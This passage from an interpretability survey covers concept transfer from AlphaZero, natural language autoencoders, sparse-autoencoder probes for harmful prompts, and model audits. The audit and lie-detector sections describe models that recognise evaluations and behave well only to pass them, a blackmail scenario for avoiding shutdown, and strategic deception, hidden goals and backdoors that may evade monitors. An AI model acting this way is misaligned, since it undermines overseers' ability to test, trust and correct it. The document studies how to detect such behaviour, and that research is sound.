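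*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious problem. With only 1,024 items, a photo's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, so two models can agree just by recognising broad categories. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of items to 15 million, the image-text score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in similarly enlarged sets, so the measure alone does not explain the drop. Agreement between images and text remained stable only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, which again tests broad categories.

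Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, those with higher scores on reasoning tests no longer matched vision models more closely. Longer captions improved the match, but only up to a length of between 100 and 250 words.

These results are evidence against the idea that every network will discover the same fine-grained concepts, but they don't show that people can't understand the differences. In one of Koepke and colleagues' examples, both models make matches that anyone can understand. The vision model matches a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches the car's caption with one about the same model of car.

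High agreement between two language models doesn't show that they use human concepts either. They learn from similar text with the same objective, so both could learn a useful distinction that people have never made. These studies compare networks with each other and don't measure whether a person can understand what the networks share.

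## Can people learn a model's unfamiliar concepts?

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues took concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four chess grandmasters, to see whether people can learn what a network has learned. The grandmasters all hold or have held world championship titles. The study first appeared as a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

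### From AlphaZero's search to a set of puzzles

The researchers defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that can help another player or program with a task. They looked for concepts that explain plans, or deliberate sequences of moves. They assumed that AlphaZero represents each concept as a direction, so they may have missed any that lie on curves.

In any position, AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play and rejects others. The researchers recorded the network's activations at each step of the preferred line and of a rejected one. They then looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfies

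v · (activation in the preferred line) ≥ v · (activation in the rejected line)

at every step. Suppose that subtracting the rejected activations from the preferred ones gives (1, 0.2), (0.8, −0.5) and (1.2, 0.1) at three steps. The direction (1, 0) passes because its dot product with all three is positive, but (0, 1) fails at the second step. When a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality runs the other way.

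To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers used positions from its own games in which two versions of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move. Many of the resulting vectors still represented well-known ideas or fitted only a single position, so two filters followed:

- **Teachability.** The researchers collected more positions that fitted each vector. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20 per cent of them, trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It had to learn more from these positions than from random ones in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
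- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations, first on human games and then on its own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1 per cent of what was left.

The novelty filter shows that a concept is unusual in human games, but people may still know it. A grandmaster might know an idea that rarely suits the positions people reach.

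### What the grandmasters learned

Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts in three phases, usually with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

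| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 per cent after it. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because scores changed by whole puzzles and this mix of rises, ties and falls implies a standard error across concepts of at least 0.3. The gain is therefore less certain than the reported error implies, and Schut and colleagues present the study only as a proof of concept.

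The grandmasters may also have improved without learning the concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's surprising answers, they might have looked harder for counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility but think it less likely for top players, who routinely look for such moves. A control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped settle the question. The researchers used this control for the student network but compared the grandmasters only with their own earlier scores.

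One concept shows how hard it is to tell what a player has learned. In one of its puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provoking Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The pawn move weakens the defences around Black's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. Without it, White would be losing. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice beside its own king. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

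Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, but they admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster may have learned to apply a concept that nobody can yet define, much as Cummins's repair expert checks the plug without reasoning about it. Or the grandmaster may have learned something cruder, such as a taste for quiet moves before a sacrifice. Matching AlphaZero's moves doesn't show which of these the grandmaster learned. In a better test of understanding, players would predict where the plan stops working, or sort new positions by whether the concept applies.

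The study is still the most direct evidence that people can learn some of a superhuman program's unfamiliar ideas. It can't show what share of such ideas people could learn, because the researchers kept only concepts that another network had learned easily from a few examples. The 97.6 per cent that failed this filter weren't necessarily beyond human understanding, since many of the original vectors weren't general concepts.

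### Giving a model a new word

Puzzles suit chess because AlphaZero's choice can serve as the correct answer. For language models, Been Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero study, and three colleagues tried adding words to the model's vocabulary. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, argues that existing human languages are not up to describing what models learn. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, describe the method:

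1. Add a token to the vocabulary and give it the embedding of an existing word unrelated to the concept.
2. Put the token into requests such as "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ stands for the new word, and pair each request with an answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
3. Train only the new word's embedding, so that the model becomes more likely to give the first kind of answer. Everything else in the model stays fixed.
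4. Ask the model what the word means.
5. Replace the word with the model's description and check whether the answers still show the concept.

The last step matters because the model could invent a plausible description. To score it, Hewitt and colleagues calculate how much of the difference between the model's usual answers and the training examples a word or description reproduces:

gap closed = (new score − usual score) / (training score − usual score)

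For instance, Gemma 3 4B normally averaged 42.9 sentences per answer, while the examples for a "single sentence" word averaged 1.2. A word that reduced the model's average to two sentences would close 98 per cent of the gap (40.9 / 41.7).

They trained words for seven simple concepts, with 2,100 examples each. To get a full description of each word, they asked the model 12 questions about it and had a stronger model summarise the answers as an instruction. They also asked for single-word synonyms.

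| Concept | New word | Full description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The full descriptions usually worked nearly as well as the words, although nobody had trained the model to describe the words. But a description can score well without being accurate. The one for wrong answers included instructions to reply with a random word or string of characters. It produced answers that were even more wrong than the training examples, so it probably described a more extreme concept. The summarising model may also have based its descriptions on how Gemma behaved while answering the questions, rather than on what Gemma wrote about the word. Hewitt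 and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like".

Some of the synonyms would puzzle a person. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms". Strange requests don't always shorten the answer, though. Another suggested synonym, "record", had no effect on Gemma.

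Some other odd synonyms probably reflect what was left of the word each new word started from, as well as what training added. The word for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The word for frequent use of "like" started with the embedding of "single", and Gemma listed "solitary", "lone" and "single" as its synonyms.

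Most of these concepts already have ordinary names, so the results don't show that the method works on unfamiliar ones. The closest case was a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. The word worked 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt contained five examples instead. This property is hard for a person to recognise, but the researchers still had to define it before they could collect examples. To apply the method to an unknown feature inside a model, researchers would first need outputs that show the feature, perhaps produced by steering the model with an SAE latent.

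### Letting models explain activations in ordinary language

A researcher can also ask a model about an activation directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them. These oracles matched or beat other interpretability methods on tests of finding hidden behaviour in models. But their answers can be hard to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study of safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to verify. The question can also suggest an answer that the activation doesn't contain.

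Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid the leading question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The verbaliser V receives an activation h and writes a few hundred tokens of explanation. The reconstructor R sees only that explanation and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the error

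‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Both copies first train on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text that led to each activation. Without this step, some early versions produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. After full training, the NLAs for three Claude models explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

Unlike an SAE, an NLA has no fixed dictionary, and it could in principle describe information that no single direction represents. But its verbaliser writes in existing words, so it has to paraphrase or leave out any concept the model uses that has no name. The missing 20 to 40 per cent of the variance could include such concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information, such as the trigger for a hidden backdoor, can't be put into words at all.

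### Does the explanation describe the activation?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction, so the two copies were probably not using a hidden code. They also edited explanations to try to change the model's behaviour. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the explanation mentioned a planned rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and the related words to match, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. This worked about half the time.

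A second edit is more convincing because it didn't name the desired output. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation produced a vector that made odd answers much more common. A random vector had less effect.

But the explanations often made false claims about the text the model was reading. Given a passage on Korean history, an NLA might name a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

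Reconstruction doesn't prevent such errors, because a description can identify something without being accurate. "The tall baker in the red hat" may pick out one man in a crowd even if he is a butcher. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that the training objective has this weakness, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested it. A monitoring model compared the true account of an activation with an alternative. It chose the true account in all 320 comparisons when the alternative described a different activation, but in only 56 to 64 per cent of comparisons when the alternative was fluent and contained one, two or four falsified claims. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

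In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found another weakness in the objective. Suppose one explanation fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often, while another fits 0 half the time and −1.41 or 1.41 the rest. Either way, the reconstructor's best guess is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so the objective scores them equally. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit an explanation, and it limited the growth of false claims during training.

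Another danger is that a description reflects the verbaliser's own knowledge of the world instead of the target model's. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that this often happened, and showed that a verbaliser could do well on a common test without access to the target model's activations.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, therefore looked for information that a model has but can't easily report. They asked Qwen3 8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age group, the historical period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its activations than when it read the text itself, so the explanations revealed knowledge that ordinary questions didn't.

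These are still familiar categories with known answers, and Claude Opus 4.8 was much better than Qwen at judging them from the text alone. If no person or stronger model could recognise a concept, there would be no known answers to check against.

More training doesn't necessarily make explanations more informative. Bazzani and Mossing found that every test score rose during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, explanations became less informative about the historical period and about methods for solving mathematics problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. They also rewarded true claims and penalised false ones near the end of training, which made the explanations more accurate. When they did this from the start, the explanations became vague.

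So far, the best way to check an unfamiliar explanation is to use it to predict something new, such as the effect of an edit, and then test the prediction. A partly wrong explanation can still pass this test, just as Hewitt and colleagues' description of wrong answers produced the intended behaviour but also other behaviour.

### Proofs found by AI

In mathematics, by contrast, a computer can check a proof even if no one understands it. In early November 2026, an AI system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits on how far quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). According to Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), the proof has a certificate from Lean, a language for machine-checked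 proofs, and human experts have gone through it and understood it. So people could understand this proof even though they had long failed to find one.

Later that month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), from Understanding AI, described how he had found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, or 425,000 pages at 40 lines a page. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), too soon for anyone to have read it. A version posted five days after the first had 76,000 lines, or about 1,900 pages, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed both by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*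 (2026). The second version is less than half a per cent as long, so most of the original length was unnecessary. Something that looks too complex for people may sometimes have a much shorter form, although people won't necessarily understand that form either.

Proofs are only partly comparable to internal features. A proof is an output written in a formal language that people designed, and it may use only familiar concepts even if the model found it by unfamiliar means. A reader who understood every line still wouldn't know which features led the model to try that approach. A very long proof could also consist of many routine steps, so its length doesn't show that the model's concepts are alien.

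Mistakes are also easier to catch when shortening a proof than when summarising an activation. If someone cuts a proof from 17 million lines to 76,000 and makes a mistake, Lean rejects the result. When an NLA turns thousands of numbers into a few paragraphs, a false claim can remain because the reconstructor can still identify the activation.

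## What can a safety check based on features establish?

In enumerative safety, researchers aim to list all of a neural network's features and confirm that none of them leads to harmful behaviour. The check is meant to be exhaustive, like that of the proof assistant Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, explained why ordinary testing is not enough. Researchers would like to say that a model will never lie, but machine learning usually measures average performance on inputs like the ones tested. Suppose a model tells no lies in 10,000 test conversations. If later conversations resemble the tests, we can be 95 per cent confident only that it lies in fewer than about 3 in 10,000. If they don't, we learn much less. A complete list of features might avoid this problem, because researchers would check a finite number of features instead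 of an endless variety of inputs. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative.

Elhage and colleagues had set out the proposal in more detail in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If each neuron in a network represented one feature, listing the features would mean listing the neurons. Superposition would rule this out, so they saw it as the main obstacle. They also recognised that the aim should not be to show that a model has no feature for deception, because a model that understands people has to represent deception. It would be more useful to show that its deception features play no part in certain circuits, such as those that choose its answers. The check therefore has to cover the connections between features as well as the features.

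### Four assumptions

For such a check to rule out a harmful behaviour, four things have to be true:

- Every computation that matters for safety involves a feature.
- The list of features is complete.
- People can understand each entry.
- Each entry keeps its meaning in every context.

Each challenge to the strong feature hypothesis puts at least one of these in doubt:

| Challenge | Assumption in doubt | How the check could miss something |
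|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Every relevant computation involves a feature | The model pursues a goal through many separate habits, without a feature for the goal |
| Faults in dictionaries | The list is complete | The feature lies in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild |
| Curved features | The list is complete | The list contains pieces of a shape but not how they fit together |
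| Features spread over layers | The list is complete, and people can understand each entry | One layer contains only a part that looks harmless |
| Unfamiliar concepts | People can understand each entry | Nobody can tell whether the entry is dangerous |
| Changes of context | Each entry keeps its meaning | A direction labelled "factual" stops tracking the facts during a conversation |

Researchers could fix some of these problems without giving up the approach. A list of features can include curves as well as directions, and a crosscoder can cover several layers. Tacit knowledge is harder to deal with, because even a perfect list would leave it out.

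Small error rates also matter. If researchers labelled all 34 million latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary and got 99.9 per cent right, 34,000 labels would be wrong. A high share of latents with good labels can also be misleading. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which most latents each detect a specific pair of words, while the few others reconstruct the activations. With a million latents and 4,000-dimensional activations, 996,000 latents could have perfect labels while the other 4,000 were unintelligible. Over 99 per cent of the dictionary would be interpretable, but researchers would understand very little about the model. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting scores that weight each latent by how often it is active.

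### Examples and guarantees

These gaps matter less to someone who only wants to find examples of worrying behaviour. If researchers find a direction that a model uses to deceive people, and confirm that changing it changes the behaviour, they have shown that the model can deceive. This holds even if the rest of the model consists of curves, tacit habits or concepts that nobody understands.

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith calls such findings existence proofs and contrasts them with exhaustive guarantees. An existence proof requires only that the feature in question has a form researchers can find. A guarantee covers everything in the model, so one based on a list of directions requires the strong feature hypothesis to be true. Smith concludes that people who accept his objections should be sceptical of plans to find all the features first in the expectation that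 safety will then be easy.

A search that finds nothing can still be informative, depending on how often it would have found a real problem. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is deceptive, and our method detects 80 per cent of deceptive models with no false alarms. If it finds nothing, the chance of deception falls to about 2 per cent (0.02 / 0.92). But researchers can usually measure the detection rate only on models they have made deceptive themselves. Deception that arises by accident, or that a model conceals, may be harder to find.

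### Do SAEs help to detect harmful requests?

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect when a user wants the model to do something harmful. They expected a probe that reads only a few SAE latents to work better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe. An ordinary probe can use every number in the activation, so it has more opportunities to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

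They used Gemma 2 9B and trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only how many words it had. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating a text in capital letters.

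The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and on similar new ones, and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. No single SAE latent could properly separate even the training prompts. Probes that combined about 20 latents could, and they also worked on similar new prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

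The SAEs also lost relevant information. When the researchers trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations, the score on familiar prompts fell by less than 0.003. On unfamiliar prompts, it fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the retrained ones. The 0.048 fall means the probes ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the linear probe combines many other concepts. The SAE may also have missed some relevant directions or learned them badly. Whatever the reason, someone who relied on the SAE's list of features would have done worse at detecting harmful intent than someone who trained a probe instead.

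The SAEs were useful for checking the data. One of the latents that best separated the two groups of prompts seemed to detect question marks, which led the team to realise that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected this before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods could also find such flaws, and that adding SAE probes to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. An Anthropic team did find a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse, where combining evidence from the whole prompt helped.

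The DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority partly because of this result and partly because other groups had found problems with using SAEs for probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a broader change the team had made by December 2025, when it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses measurable tasks related to safety and tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and steering. It still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but prefers to build a dataset when it already knows what it wants to study.

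### Features in model audits

This kind of discovery is well suited to audits. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to find it. The first group knew the answer, so the exercise could test whether the tools worked on this model. Google DeepMind lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs.

Auditors of commercial models don't have a known answer to check their findings against. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests fell to 0 per cent. According to Google DeepMind, this was largely because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the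 safety report published with the model, covers the effects of such steering in scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving and in longer audits.

This is good evidence that the original tests missed something. It doesn't show that the true rate is 8 per cent, because steering can have side effects and may not have removed all the model's awareness of the test. It is also better evidence for directions than for SAE dictionaries, because the best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and SAEs did no better.

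Later audits have used dictionaries alongside other methods. Anthropic used SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles to investigate the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6. It also published an extensive alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. *White-Box Interpretability*, which summarises the methods used in that assessment, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Its latents were given labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A latent for manipulation can be active just because the model is reading about manipulation, so the researchers also estimated how much each latent influenced the output.

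The audit of Opus 4.6 also used natural language autoencoders, which have no fixed list of features. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a scenario in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model refused without mentioning that the situation might be a test, but the explanations of its activations included "safety evaluation context". In ten of 16 evaluations, the explanations indicated this kind of awareness more than 5 per cent of the time, though the model rarely mentioned it. Such explanations are often wrong about details but more reliable about broad themes like this one. In a later system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, although this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far.

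These audits found specific problems that behavioural tests alone could have missed. They didn't need a complete list of features, but they couldn't rule out problems that the tools didn't reveal.

### What happens to a lie detector when the context changes?

A lie detector could compare what a model represents as true with what it writes. If the two differ, the model may be lying rather than making an honest mistake. This requires a truth probe whose output means the same thing throughout a conversation. The reversals Lampinen and colleagues found show that this isn't guaranteed.

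If the probe really detects what the current speaker accepts as true, it would miss falsehoods that the model states while playing a character who believes them. It could also flag true statements that the character would reject. Changing the threshold would not help, because the false statements would score higher than the true ones.

Olah describes a related problem with probes. An image model may have features for snouts, fur and eyes in one layer and a feature for a dog's head only in the next. A probe trained on the earlier layer can still predict dogs accurately by combining the features there. A probe for lying might similarly combine features for an evasive tone and for subjects people tend to lie about. It would do well on examples that resemble its training data and fail on a confident lie about something else. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit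 thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score very well on a test set and still miss strategic deception.

Researchers therefore need to test lie detectors in long conversations, in different roles and on subjects absent from the training data. The tests also need to include false statements the model makes without intending to deceive, and true statements it uses to mislead people. Even then, good results would apply only to contexts like the ones tested, which is the limitation Olah hoped a complete list of features would overcome. SAEs have not overcome it so far. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* notes that attempts to use feature maps for lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods.

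### How reliable could interpretability become?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including deception, power-seeking and weaknesses to jailbreaks. He argues that testing behaviour is unreliable for this purpose because a deceptive model will try to appear honest. He set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and said he would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable scan within five to ten years.

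Amodei's evidence was the rapid progress of the previous few years, from finding a few interpretable neurons to finding 30 million features and tracing some of the circuits that connect them. He also cited an exercise in which several teams, some with the help of interpretability tools, found a flaw that others had planted in a model. But he estimated that even a small model might have a billion concepts, of which 30 million would be only 3 per cent, and he worried that very powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready. His goal is more modest than enumerative safety, since a scan can detect most problems without a complete list of features.

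In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains why he no longer believes that interpretability is a realistic way to make powerful systems highly reliable. He thinks behavioural tests have serious flaws, but that interpretability's are just as serious. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no list of true features to check the results against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy heuristics alongside some clean structure. Nanda guesses that deception belongs to the clean part, but he isn't sure. He also asks how much of a model researchers would have to understand to rule out deception, and whether even 99.99 per cent would be enough.

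Nanda recommends combining several imperfect methods. Even an unreliable probe could help if it takes little compute. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 1 per cent of honest responses. Out of a million responses, it would flag about 10,090, of which only 90 would be deceptive. A flag would be a poor basis for accusing a model of lying, but a check that takes more compute would then have to examine only about 1 per cent of the responses. The combination works best if the methods make different mistakes. Nanda makes a possible exception for a future in which large numbers of AI researchers work on the problem, since they might make breakthroughs or examine every latent in detail.

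Amodei and Nanda disagree less than it might seem. Amodei was talking about finding most problems, while Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. Nanda also corrected his post to say that Amodei had not explicitly called interpretability the only reliable way to detect deception. They still differ on how much the tools are likely to improve. Nanda was more pessimistic about the field's original ambitions in a later interview with Robert Wiblin, who summarised Nanda's view as that the most ambitious version was "probably dead". In its 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic described its interpretability methods as experiments with practical tools, a more modest role than the scan Amodei had in mind.

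One reader of Nanda's post suggested a way to avoid having to prove that a model contains no deception. If researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could build a substitute from only those parts, and any deception in the other 0.1 per cent would never run. Another reader replied that existing explanations accounted for at most 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models they described. A second objection was that the understood parts could still carry hidden information in their exact numerical values. Cross-layer transcoders come closest to such a substitute, but the models built from them still differ a lot from the originals.

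Barez and colleagues warned in 2026 that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire was much more hopeful that year. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that they can now understand most neurons in modern language models. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" had one main function. (Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles.) Mowshowitz considers this result important but thinks some people greatly exaggerated it.

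If the estimate holds up, it would support two of the assumptions behind enumerative safety. Neurons don't have to be learned the way a dictionary does, so a list of them would be complete for the MLP layers and would not depend on a random seed. People could also understand most of its entries. But a model with a million neurons has two million poles, and 200,000 of them would still not have one main job. A neuron's main job may also not cover what it does when it is only weakly active. And people could know what each neuron does without knowing what the neurons do together.
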